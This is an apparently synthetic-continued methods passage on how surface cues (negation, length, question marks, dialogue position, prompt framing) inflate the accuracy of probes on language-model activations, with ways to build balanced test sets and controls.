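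The meaning of negated emotion words varies similarly in Chinese. *Bu kaixin* ("not happy") normally means "unhappy", whereas *bu xingfen* ("not excited") can be quite neutral. *Bu gaoxing*, also literally "not happy", can describe sadness or annoyance, depending on context. In both languages, "not angry" usually just means the absence of anger.

Suppose a probe has to detect happiness in "happy", "not happy", "sad" and "not sad". The labels form an exclusive-or only if "not sad" counts as happy, but many readers would call it neutral. If the researcher labels it neutral, only plain "happy" counts as happy, and a linear rule on the emotion word and the negation word can score 100%, so the test no longer shows that the model combines the two. Even in Leung's sentences, "not terrible" is faint praise and counts as positive only by convention.

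Negating events may work better than negating emotion words. "She got the job" and "She didn't lose her job after all" both suggest good feelings, while "She didn't get the job" and "She lost her job" suggest bad ones. Neither the event nor the negation predicts the label by itself. All four labels are fairly clear, though human readers would still need to confirm them.

The uncertainty also affects how to judge a probe's scores. If a happiness score falls to zero for "not happy", the probe may have handled the negation correctly, since "not happy" literally means only the absence of happiness. Anthropic's check on Claude gave this kind of result in the late layers. A negative score would be reasonable only if the probe's scale runs from happiness to sadness.

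### Replacing "not" with "very"

A fall in the score still doesn't prove that the probe has responded to negation, because inserting any word changes the activations. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (Kletz, Amsili and Candito, 2023) therefore compared "not" with another adverb. It tested models that fill in a missing word, on texts such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to [blank]." It kept only the texts in which the model repeated the verb ("smoke" here), so the repetition rate started at 100%.

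They then changed the second sentence to "She isn't happy to", which rules out "smoke", and measured how much the repetition rate fell. In the control, the sentence began "She is very happy to", so "smoke" remained a natural answer. A model that understands negation should repeat the verb much less often after "isn't", while adding "very" should barely change the rate. If the rate falls in both cases, the drop may come from adding a word.

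Another control put a negation in both sentences: "Jessica is a dancer who doesn't like to smoke. She isn't happy to [blank]." "Smoke" is again a natural answer, so a model that avoids repeating the verb after any negation would fail. Kletz and colleagues tested four versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which are old models, and only the large RoBERTa model met their criteria reasonably well. The large BERT model passed the basic test but failed the controls, which shows that a test without controls can be misleading.

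An emotion probe needs the same kind of comparison, but "very" is a poor neutral word. "Very happy" expresses more happiness than "happy", and in Strohm and Klinger's tweets, words like "very" roughly doubled the weight that joy words gave to joy. A probe's score should therefore rise after "very" and fall after "not", so the difference between the two scores exaggerates the effect of negation. If the score falls after both, the probe is probably reacting to the insertion of an extra word. "Indeed", which the prompts about amphibians used, is a better match for "not" because it barely changes the meaning.

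The counterpart of the double negation for emotion probes is a sentence such as "I'm not just happy, I'm thrilled", which should still get a high happiness score despite the "not".

Researchers can generate many of these sentences automatically, but the edits may introduce new cues. Rezaei and Blanco wrote rules for adding or removing "not", "n't" and "never", and found that 96 of 100 edited sentences were correct. To make the negated sentences sound natural, the rules also change "some" to "any" and "already" to "yet". A probe could learn "any" or "yet" in place of "not", so researchers have to balance these words across the labels too. Rezaei and Blanco also tried GPT-4 and Llama 2, but both made further changes that preserved the original meaning, so some sentences labelled as negated would be mislabelled.

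## Question-and-answer format as a cue

Many of the texts that researchers probe are part of a question-and-answer exchange, and this format can reveal the label. The text may be a question, which in GoEmotions correlates with the labels curiosity and confusion. It may be a reply whose length or style lets a classifier predict the label without seeing the question. Or the researcher may put the text inside a question, such as "What emotion does this text express?", before reading the activations. Most of the evidence on replies and prompts concerns other labels, such as truth and warmth, so its relevance to emotion probes is partly inferred.

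### "No" and "nothing" in true answers

TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions. The original multiple-choice version had a flaw: a small classifier could often pick the right answer without reading the question. In 2025 its creators released a version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tested whether the answers in this version still give themselves away. They described each answer by six features:

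- whether it begins with a negation
- how many negation words it contains
- how often it uses hedging words, which express uncertainty
- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- the share of its words that are distinct

They trained a logistic regression on these features, using the 1,580 answers to 790 questions and keeping both answers to each question in the same fold. It classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. Without the two negation features, AUROC fell to 0.592, so negation provided most of the signal.

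The word "no" appears in 195 of the correct answers (25%) and 49 of the incorrect ones (6%). A rule that labels an answer true whenever it contains "no" would score 59%. "Nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones.

True answers are often negative partly because of the subject matter. If a question asks what happens to people who break a mirror, the true answer is that nothing in particular happens. Namjoo and colleagues accept that a negative answer is often appropriate, but argue that wording shouldn't reveal this much in a general test of truthfulness. A truth probe trained on these answers could learn to detect negative wording instead of truth. Truth probes trained only on plain statements had a different problem, because their training data contained no negation.

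### Removing the pairs that reveal the most

Namjoo and colleagues then removed question-answer pairs until the six features were almost useless. Their procedure, Audit-Prune, works as follows:

1. Train the six-feature classifier on all the pairs and note the weight it gives each feature.
2. For each pair, calculate how far the correct and incorrect answers differ on each feature, in standard deviations.
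3. Give the pair a score that adds up these differences, counting only those that point the same way as the average difference in the dataset.
4. Remove the pair with the highest score, retrain the classifier and recalculate everything.
5. Repeat until the cross-validated AUROC is no higher than a chosen limit, here 0.53.
6. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that don't push AUROC above the limit.

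The score of pair *i* is

b_i = Σ over features *f* of |β_f| · |Δ_if|, counting *f* only if Δ_if has the same sign as the average difference

where β_f is the classifier's weight for the feature and Δ_if is the difference between the pair's two answers. Suppose, in an invented example, that correct answers tend to be longer and contain more negations, and that the weights are 0.8 for negation and 0.2 for length. A pair whose correct answer has two standard deviations more negation but is one standard deviation shorter scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, because its length goes against the trend and doesn't count. A pair whose correct answer has less negation and is also shorter scores zero. The procedure thus removes pairs that strongly follow the pattern and keeps the counterexamples.

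The final set has 476 pairs, 89 of them restored in the last step. On this set, the six-feature classifier has an AUROC of 0.528 and an accuracy of 52.2%. Retraining after each removal was important, because AUROC never fell below 0.58 when the researchers calculated the scores only once and removed pairs in that order. AFLite, an older method that removes the pairs that are easiest to classify using a language model's embeddings, gave an AUROC of 0.603 with the same number of pairs left.

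The 0.528 figure isn't an independent test, because the procedure continues until that number is low enough. It also covers only six features. Namjoo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small language model trained only on the answers chose the correct one 83% of the time. Much of that accuracy probably comes from knowledge of the subject, since an answer often makes clear what the question was, but some may come from cues that the six features miss.

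Pruning also changed the mix of topics. Only 6 of 22 questions about superstitions and 3 of 16 about nutrition remain, compared with 78 of 100 in the general "misconceptions" category and all 11 about a speaker's location. Categories with many "nothing happens" answers will lose more questions, so the pruned set measures a somewhat different range of knowledge, although Namjoo and colleagues describe the pruning as broad because every category keeps at least one pair.

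Pruning barely changed the ranking of language models. Across 14 open models, the rank correlation between scores on the full and pruned sets was 0.915. Random subsets of the same size had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full set, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the pruned set. The pruned set's lower correlation could be due to chance, or some models may have relied on the cues more than others, in which case the ranking should change.

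### Truth probes on answers with reversed cues

To find out whether probes use these cues, Namjoo and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the activations of nine language models, once with all of TruthfulQA and once with the pruned set. They tested these probes on two sets of 131 questions. The first, an anti-shortcut set, has new questions about similar misconceptions. A language model wrote the answers so that the false one had the negation, hedging and extra length that usually go with true ones. The second set has factual questions, with answers written without any instructions about style. In both sets, the probe chooses between two answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

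| Accuracy | Reversed cues, full training set | Reversed cues, pruned training set | Natural answers, full training set | Natural answers, pruned training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| ModernBERT | 61.8% | 73.3% | 53.4% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.8% | 57.3% | 61.1% | 58.8% |
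| Six surface features only | 0% | 0% | 59.5% | 67.9% |

The Llama probe trained on the full set chose the false answer almost three quarters of the time. Pruning the training set raised accuracy on the reversed answers for eight of the nine models, and five of the increases were statistically significant. Training on random sets of 476 pairs didn't help the Llama probe, which scored 24.2%, so the pruned set's smaller size doesn't explain the improvement. This is good evidence that several probes relied on the style of the answers, or on something closely tied to it.

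Even after pruning, the Llama probe scored below 50%, so it may still have relied on some of the cues. The results on the natural answers are weak evidence that the probes detect truth, because the six-feature classifier did about as well. The true and false answers apparently differed in style, though nobody had asked for that.

### The length of a reply

Namjoo and colleagues applied the same six features to 13 other datasets. The features worked better on HaluEval QA, a benchmark for detecting invented answers, than on TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.973. The invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a classifier can do very well by measuring length. A later benchmark, HaluBench, copied 10,000 of these examples, and the six features reached 0.971 on them. By contrast, AUROC was only 0.509 on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks.

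Length is harder to interpret when the label concerns tone. For *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) had language models write 1,000 sets of five replies, ranging from very cold to very warm. The replies in each set were supposed to give the same answer, state the same facts and agree with the user to the same degree, differing only in how friendly and considerate they were to the user.

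The researchers then trained classifiers to label each reply as cold, neutral or warm. Cold and warm each cover two of the five levels, so a classifier that labels every reply cold, or every reply warm, scores 40%.

| Classifier input | Accuracy on three classes |
|---|---|
| Word count | 48.3% |
| Seven surface features | 65.6% |
| ModernBERT's activations | 72.4% |
| Weighted word frequencies | 74.3% |

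The seven features are counts of words, characters, sentences, punctuation and two types of pronoun ("we" and "you"). The linear probe on ModernBERT's activations beat these features by only seven points and did slightly worse than word frequencies, so its 72.4% accuracy is no evidence that ModernBERT represents warmth beyond vocabulary and surface form.

Word count matters more when replies to the same question are compared, though it looks like a weak cue here. The very warm reply was longer than the very cold one in 79.5% of the sets, and by an average of 7.7 words over all sets. The direction Ogasawara and colleagues used for steering comes from these two extremes, so it may well partly reflect length.

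They had anticipated this and tried to vary and restrict the length of the replies, but they say this only partly worked. The difficulty is that a curt answer is cold partly because it is short, and the word "we" can express solidarity. A test set in which cold and warm replies have the same length would remove this ambiguity, but it would also exclude some typical cold replies.

### Position in a dialogue

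A classifier can also learn where in a conversation a label usually applies. In emotion-cause extraction, a model receives a dialogue and an utterance that expresses an emotion, and has to decide which utterances caused that emotion. The cause is often nearby, perhaps in the same utterance, so distance alone helps predict it.

Pan, Xia and Chan (2026), in *They Are Not the Same*, studied this with 86,075 pairs of utterances from acted conversations. They trained four models to decide whether one utterance caused the emotion in another, then trained simple classifiers to predict the models' decisions from the distance between the two utterances, their position in the dialogue, whether the speaker was the same, the emotion labels, the lengths and the overlap in vocabulary. The classifiers didn't receive the words themselves, or any audio or video. They predicted the decisions of a model that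 uses text and audio with an AUROC of 0.851, and the AUROC ranged from 0.833 to 0.855 across the four models.

These are predictions of the models' decisions, not of the emotion's cause. A high value doesn't prove that the models took a shortcut. If causes are usually close to the emotions they produce, even a model that interpreted every word correctly would mostly choose nearby utterances, and distance would predict its decisions well. The features also aren't entirely independent of the text, because vocabulary overlap comes from comparing words and the emotion labels come from people who knew the dialogue. The features explained less than 30% of the variation in the models' exact scores, so the content of the utterances could explain much of the rest.

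A baseline that uses only distance reached an F1 of 47.4% for causes on the correct labels, which distinguish causes, helpful context and unrelated utterances. RoBERTa, which reads the text, reached 40.3%, and the best model reached 56.7%. So distance is a strong cue in this dataset, and a model can score fairly well without understanding what caused an emotion.

Pan and colleagues also compared cases where distance and the correct label conflict. RoBERTa wrongly marked 29% of nearby non-causes with overlapping vocabulary as causes, but recognised only 11.6% of the distant utterances that were causes. The other three models had similar results. This suggests that closeness and shared words influence the models' decisions. However, the nearby group has an average distance of only 0.3 turns, so most of its pairs probably match an utterance with itself. The distant group has only 92 pairs.

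These models learned to find causes, so the results don't apply directly to a probe that classifies emotions. Such a probe could still rely on similar cues if, for example, anger were more common late in a dialogue, and an ordinary held-out test would not reveal this.

### Thirty-six ways to frame the same task

A prompt template can affect a probe even when the text inside it stays the same. The clearest measurements concern evaluation awareness, the property that Devbunova studied, rather than emotion. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) uses six framings that tell a model it is being tested and six that present the same task as ordinary use, which gives 36 contrasts. For each contrast, Noël put identical tasks into both framings and took the difference between the average activations, in ten open models with up to 7 billion parameters.

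When Noël used the same two framings but different tasks, the resulting directions had a cosine of 0.9995. When the framings differed, the average was 0.37. A simple model explains both numbers. If a framing adds a vector to the activation of whatever task it surrounds, then

(task + test framing) − (task + ordinary framing) = test framing − ordinary framing

The task cancels out, so adding more tasks hardly changes the direction. Even the direction from a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the full direction. The direction captures the difference between two particular wordings, including any parts of that difference unrelated to being tested.

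About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all 36 contrasts, 40% was specific to the test framing, and 32% was specific to the ordinary framing. The average cosine of 0.37 includes pairs of contrasts that share one of their two framings. For pairs that share neither, these percentages imply a cosine of about 0.27.

The choice of framing also affected conclusions about model size. Researchers score a direction by how far its AUROC is from 0.5 at the best layer, then test whether larger models score higher. In four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 across contrasts. It was positive for 21 contrasts and negative for 15. Two published studies disagree about the sign, and both results fall within this range. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the pattern wasn't simply noise, because each contrast gave much the same trend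 on separate halves of the test items. Correlations of both signs also appeared in two other model families.

Noël estimated how well a score would distinguish between models with *k* contrasts and *n* groups of test items:

reliability = σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_model×prompt / k + σ²_model×item / n + σ²_rest / (k·n))

The numerator is the variation due to real differences between models. The second term in the denominator is large when different prompts rank the models differently. With one contrast and one group of items, reliability was 0.018, where 1 would be perfect. With unlimited items it would rise only to 0.021, but with unlimited contrasts it would reach 0.54. In another model family, reliability reached 0.263, which is still low.

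The two classes in the standard test set also differ in format. The "test" items are multiple-choice questions about the model itself, and the other items are real user requests. A classifier that only counts words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" for the test items and "write" for the user requests.

As a control, Noël took the prompt pairs from one of the published studies and randomly chose which half of each pair to label "test". The direction from these shuffled pairs shouldn't represent evaluation awareness, yet it reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. One reason is that the score uses the best layer and ignores the direction's sign, so chance alone raises it above zero. Another is that any direction related to the format will separate such different items.

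### Instructions around emotional texts

Noël put the two classes into different framings, so the wording of the framing defined the direction, but emotion datasets normally put the same instruction around the angry and calm texts. A fixed instruction can't reveal the label by itself, and if it added the same vector to every activation, subtracting one class from the other would remove it. The cosine of 0.37 therefore doesn't estimate how much emotion probes vary between templates. It would be more relevant to a vector from prompts that tell a model to act angry or calm, because their wording differs between the classes.

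But a shared instruction still changes how the model processes the text, which is why adding one made Maheswaran and Desarkar's probes so much more accurate on tweets. They also found that the layers where emotions are easiest to read depend on the type of instruction. A claim that a model represents emotion in a certain layer therefore applies to the model with a particular prompt.

Differences between best layers also need an error estimate. In Noël's reanalysis of a published study on evaluation awareness, resampling the test items moved the best layer across 26% of the network in a typical model and 83% in the most extreme one, because several layers had almost the same score. If an emotion probe's accuracy is similarly flat across layers, noise alone could make an emotion appear to be in different layers under two templates.

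## How to build a test set that controls for shortcuts

Ordinary test sets hide shortcuts because in most of their texts the cue points to the right label. A shortcut-controlled test set has enough texts of every kind, with the cue and without it, for the cue to carry no information about the label. Researchers can build one for an emotion probe as follows:

1. Define the emotion and decide what a good score is supposed to show.
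2. List the surface features that could go with the label.
3. Measure how closely each feature goes with the label in the training data.
4. Score a classifier that sees only those features.
5. Select or write texts for every combination of emotion and cue.
6. Have people label the texts without knowing the intended labels.
7. Score the probe on each combination separately.

### Defining the emotion and listing the cues

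An emotion's definition determines which texts are clear cases. If curiosity means a strong desire to know something, as it did for the GoEmotions raters, asking a stranger for the time doesn't qualify, even though the question is sincere. If the definition mentioned asking questions, doing so would be part of the concept and no longer a shortcut to control for.

For curiosity, the list of cues should include question marks, question words, phrases such as "I wonder", negations, emotion words, length and the source of the text. Negations are easy to undercount, because a search for "not", "no" and "never" would miss most words with a negative prefix or suffix, such as "unable" and "careless". *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) merges two earlier collections into an inventory of 214 English negation cues: 167 words with a negative prefix or suffix, 36 single words such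 as "not", "without" and "deny", and 11 phrases such as "no longer". In the paper's Wikipedia data, the three most common single-word cues account for 65% of single-word negations, while the three most common words with affixes account for only 24% of negations with affixes.

Tan and Blanco matched whole words from a list of negation cues, because a search for the prefix "a-" would find not only "atypical" but also words like "attention", which aren't negations. They matched the longest cue first, so that "no longer" counts as one cue rather than as "no". For Reddit comments, the list also needs informal spellings such as "dont", which are rare in Wikipedia. Words like "unhappy" and "hopeless" need their own category, because they are both negations and emotion words.

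Deleting the negations wouldn't remove every trace of them. Tan and Blanco trained a logistic regression on about 6,000 examples to predict from one sentence whether the next contains a negation, and it did better than chance.

### Measuring the link between cue and label

Pointwise mutual information favours rare words, so a significance test is a useful addition. For a word that appears *n* times, a share *p* of them in texts with a certain label, Gardner and colleagues calculate

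z = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

where *p*₀ is the share expected if the word and the label were unrelated. In a test of thousands of words, many will look significant by chance. For SNLI's vocabulary of 28,000 words, Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which raises the required z to about 5. With two classes of equal size, a word that appears 100 times then has to occur with one label at least 75% of the time to count as a cue. A word that appears 10,000 times needs only 52.5%.

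Correlations this weak can still influence a classifier. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model trained on SNLI and compared the 50 words most strongly linked to each label with the 50 least linked. The model gave the label 8 to 15 points more probability for the most strongly linked words, which included ordinary words such as "for" and "there". They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect could differ in full sentences.

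Their analysis removed punctuation before counting words, so it could not have identified question marks as a shortcut. For an emotion dataset, researchers should count punctuation marks as words.

The test shows whether a cue is linked to the emotion labels, and the cue-only baseline shows how accurately the cue alone predicts them. The baseline should use the same training and test texts as the probe. In the invented dataset from the first section, the question mark alone gives 75% accuracy.

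### Four groups instead of one score

Suppose that researchers train a curiosity probe on that dataset, in which 70% of the curious texts and 20% of the others have a question mark. They divide the test texts by emotion and by form, and find the following:

| Invented data | Share of ordinary test set | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Curious questions | 35% | 95% |
| Curious statements | 15% | 40% |
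| Other questions | 10% | 45% |
| Other statements | 40% | 95% |

The probe's ordinary score is

0.35 × 95 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.10 × 45 + 0.40 × 95 = 81.8%

If all four groups were the same size, overall accuracy would be the plain average of the groups' accuracies, or 68.8%. The cue therefore adds 13 points. Where the question mark points to the wrong label, the probe is right only 42.5% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. The 68.8% average hides this failure and makes the probe look like a moderately good detector of curiosity.

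These accuracies mean that the probe labels 95% of the curious questions, 55% of the other questions, 40% of the curious statements and 5% of the other statements as curious. It responds to curiosity, but more strongly to question form. It labels questions as curious 50 to 55 percentage points more often than statements with the same emotion, and curious texts 35 to 40 points more often than other texts of the same form.

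Accuracy also depends on the probe's threshold. A probe could score every curious statement above every non-curious one and still label most of the curious ones "other", because the question marks in its training data pushed the threshold too high. Researchers can check for this by calculating AUROC separately for statements and questions. If both values are near 1, the activations separate curious texts from others within each form, and the probe needs a better threshold or balanced training data.

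The size of the groups limits what such a comparison can show. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* texts is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 100 texts per group, the margin of error is about 10 points for an accuracy near 50% and 4 points for one near 95%. The difference between 40% and 45% could therefore easily be chance, but the gap between either and 95% could not. Halving the margin takes four times as many texts.

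Each additional yes-or-no cue doubles the number of groups. With two classes, question marks, negations and emotion words together give 16 groups, or 1,600 texts at 100 per group. Building a separate four-group test for each cue takes fewer texts, but it can miss a probe that relies on a combination of cues, such as a question that contains "not".

### Selecting, editing and looking for conflicts

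There are several ways to fill the groups, and they differ in what they rule out.

| Design | What it excludes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Subsampling existing texts | The listed cues | Few texts in the rare groups |
| Minimal edits | The listed cues, and most differences in topic and setting | Writers' time, and new cues from the editing |
| Conflict cases only | A high score from following the cue | A probe that reverses the cue also scores well |

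Subsampling keeps the texts natural. In 1,000 texts from the invented dataset, the smallest group is the 100 questions that express no curiosity, so four equal groups would use only 400 texts. For testing, researchers can use all 1,000 texts, measure the probe's accuracy on each group and average the four results. For training, they have to discard texts or give more weight to those in the rare groups. Either way, cues that nobody listed stay in the data. For example, questions without curiosity may be mostly complaints, and a probe could recognise them by their topic.

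Minimal edits also control the subject. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), people revised texts just enough to change the label. For SNLI, they changed either the premise or the hypothesis. Revising only the premise gives the same hypothesis two different labels, much as in Niven and Kao's mirrored set. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 69% when trained on SNLI and 44% when trained on the original and revised pairs together. Trained on the revised pairs alone, it did worse than always giving the most common label.

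Including revised pairs in the training data slightly lowered full classifiers' accuracy on original test pairs. A classifier trained on 8,300 original pairs scored 77.8% on original test pairs and 44.6% on pairs with a revised premise. One trained on the same number of pairs, including revised ones, scored 73.5% and 64.6%.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made similar edits to existing datasets, including the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ and the film reviews of IMDb. *Competency Problems* later found that the edits had largely removed the link between single words and labels in BoolQ, but that the edited IMDb reviews had the same kind of links as the originals.

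The likely reason is how often the edits changed the label. For the median word, edits changed it 43% of the time in BoolQ and every time in IMDb. An editor who turns a good review into a bad one probably replaces "amazing" with "awful", so "awful" still appears mainly in bad reviews. Gardner and colleagues proved that to remove such links from biased data, edits should change the label about half the time for each word involved. The proof assumes that an editor's changes to different words are independent, which they admit is unrealistic, so they offer the result as a guideline.

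For an emotion probe, this means making both kinds of edit that *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes. Sensitivity tests change the text as little as possible so that the right label changes, and invariance tests change something that shouldn't affect the label. One subject can then supply all four groups:

- Curious question: "How did they get a piano up those stairs?"
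- Curious statement: "I'd love to know how they got a piano up those stairs."
- Other question: "Who leaves a piano on the stairs?"
- Other statement: "They left a piano on the stairs."

These edits introduce a new cue. If most curious statements contain "I'd love to know", the probe can learn that phrase, which also contains the emotion word "love". Writers should therefore include curious statements without the phrase ("I went back twice to see how they got the piano up there") and use it in texts that express annoyance ("I'd love to know what they were thinking"). It also helps to train a classifier to tell edited texts from originals, as the 2019 study did. If the classifier succeeds, the edits have a recognisable style, which becomes a cue whenever edits are more common in one class.

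The last design keeps only texts in which the cue and the label conflict. In *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of this kind, MR-Bench, from video clips of people speaking. A model has to decide whether the speaker's sentiment is positive or negative. In 620 of the clips, the words are misleading, as when someone says sarcastically that there is no place they would rather be. In another 280, the words match the speaker's sentiment but a facial expression or gesture is misleading.

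Such cases are hard to find. Wang and colleagues started with 2,040 candidates and had four text-only language models read the transcripts. They kept a candidate with misleading words only if most of the models misread it. Of the 1,337 clips that passed, three human annotators confirmed 900.

Models that could also see or hear the speaker, but weren't trained on the task, solved at most 32.7% of the clips with misleading words. A text-only model solved 5.5%, largely because of how the clips were selected. But reversing that model's answers would solve 94.4% of these clips without any sound or picture, so a high score on conflict cases doesn't prove that a model uses the right evidence. The reversed answers solve only 0.7% of the clips with truthful words, so Wang and colleagues recommend reading the two scores together. The same applies to curiosity, where a rule that calls every statement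 curious and every question "other" scores 100% on the two conflict groups and 0% on the remaining two.

### Having people check the labels

A probe's 40% accuracy on curious statements is a poor result only if those statements really express curiosity. Writers know which emotion they intended, so other people have to judge whether the statements express it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for short stories about responsibility and blame. Two psychology experts judged the stories independently, without seeing the features that the researchers had varied, such as whether a character acted on purpose. They agreed in 86.8% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.826, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The researchers kept only the 7,639 questions on which the experts agreed.

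Dropping cases that raters disagree on makes the labels more reliable but also makes the test easier. In an emotion test set, it could remove more texts from one group than another, because people may also find curiosity harder to recognise when the text contains no question. Researchers should report human agreement for each group. If raters recognise curiosity in only 70% of the curious statements, a probe that recognises it in 40% is closer to human performance than if raters had recognised it in 98%.

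Yu and colleagues also kept related texts together. Their stories cover eight types of scenario, and they trained each probe on seven types and tested it on the eighth. All versions of the piano text should be in the same set, either training or test, because a probe could otherwise recognise the subject from training. The margin of error above assumes independent texts, so it is too narrow when a few subjects supply many versions each.

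### The dispute over balancing

Researchers disagree about which cues to balance. Gardner and colleagues give the simplest answer, which is that a test of language understanding should balance every link between a single word and the label. They consider all such links spurious because context can always change what a word contributes. For example, "amazing" tends to appear in positive reviews, but they think this reflects how reviewers choose words and is little help in judging whether a machine can understand them.

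Eisenstein (2022) replied in *Informativeness and Invariance* with a small artificial language. Each sentence has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "The pizza wasn't delicious". If reviewers like pizza, "pizza" predicts positive sentiment, but replacing the word with "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment of any sentence. This correlation is worth removing because it could easily reverse among people who dislike pizza.

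Negation differs because it reverses the sentiment of an adjective. Suppose that 10% of the positive sentences and 10% of the negative ones contain "wasn't". Then "wasn't" is uncorrelated with the label, but positive adjectives appear in 90% of the positive sentences and 10% of the negative ones. To make the adjectives uninformative too, exactly half the sentences in each class must be negated. Even then, adding "wasn't" or replacing the adjective with its opposite reverses the sentiment. So a word can affect the label without being correlated with it, and the reverse is also possible. Word counts therefore can't show which correlations are spurious, and Eisenstein concludes that researchers need knowledge of the task to decide.

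*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly concludes that when the label really depends on a word, such as a negation, it is wrong to require either that the word be uninformative about the label or that the classifier ignore it.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, raise two further objections. The first is that balancing can't remove every shortcut without also removing what a model needs to learn. In their example training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the individual words are perfectly balanced. But a classifier can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then misclassify "not very good". Balancing word pairs as well would leave shortcuts in longer phrases, and balancing every combination up to the length of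 the longest text would leave nothing to learn.

Their second objection is that many of these correlations are useful knowledge. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about the situation should assume the recipient is happy. A model that had unlearned this would be worse at inferring emotions.

This second objection is weak against balanced test sets, because the model doesn't learn from a test set. Schwartz and Stanovsky raise it about training data, and they recommend putting effort into large test sets. The objection about pairs also applies to test sets. A probe could pass a test that balances question marks by relying on "how" together with a question mark, so balancing rules out only the cues it covers.

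Eisenstein's distinction seems the most useful for emotion probes. A question is just as curious without its question mark, so researchers can safely balance question marks across emotion labels. Replacing "furious" with "delighted", however, changes the emotion. A probe should respond to such words, and the test should check whether it also handles texts that negate or omit them. A set in which half of all emotion words are negated would be a legitimate test, but the probe's score on it would be a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary comments.

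Whether to balance the probe's training texts as well depends on the claim being tested. Training on ordinary data and testing on balanced groups shows what a probe learns under the usual method, while training on balanced data shows whether the activations contain the emotion apart from the cue. Devbunova trained both kinds of probe.

### Controls on the probe

Some of the best-known controls in probing research address a different problem, which is that a flexible probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

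selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the second could have memorised most of its answers. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

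Selectivity is also an imperfect measure. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that had seemed the most selective by other measures scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a model's activations can't contain information about a random task. They can, because the random tags depend only on the identity of each word, which the activations contain.

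More importantly for emotion probes, selectivity doesn't detect shortcuts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* states that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. The invented curiosity probe is a counterexample. If the control gives each text a random label, the probe should score about 50% on new texts. Its selectivity is then almost 32 points, even though it does worse than guessing whenever the question mark is misleading. Even a rule that looks only for question marks has a selectivity of 25 points.

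In a common variant, researchers train the probe on shuffled labels and test it on the real ones. Accuracy should be about 50% however flexible the probe is, because shuffled labels contain no information about the real ones. This check therefore mainly catches errors in the experiment. To see how flexible the probe is, researchers would have to measure its accuracy on the training texts with their shuffled labels. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labelling of 1,000 texts.

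A different shuffle can test whether a probe relies on more than a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Activations from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. As a control, the paper shuffles labels only among activations from the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between activations and labels. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

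To adapt this to curiosity, researchers would shuffle the labels among the questions and, separately, among the statements. In the invented data, 78% of the questions would still have the label "curiosity", so a control probe could reach 75% by detecting question marks. The real probe's 81.8% would then show that it detects something besides question marks. As in the first section, though, the gap between the two scores does not measure how much the concept contributes.

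A bag-of-words baseline, a classifier trained only on how often each word and punctuation mark appears in a text, checks for cues that nobody thought to list. If it matches the probe, as it did for warm and cold replies, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model represents more than vocabulary. On the balanced test set, the baseline should score close to chance. If it scores much higher, either the balancing missed a cue or the emotion itself is recognisable from single words.

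| Check | Detects | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Random tag for each word | A probe that memorises | Reliance on a cue |
| Shuffled labels, tested on real ones | Errors in the experiment | Reliance on a cue, or a flexible probe |
| Labels shuffled among texts with the same cue | A probe that adds nothing to that cue | Reliance on other cues |
| Cue-only baseline | Listed cues that predict the label | Whether the probe uses them |
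| Bag-of-words baseline | Any vocabulary that predicts the label | Whether the probe uses it |
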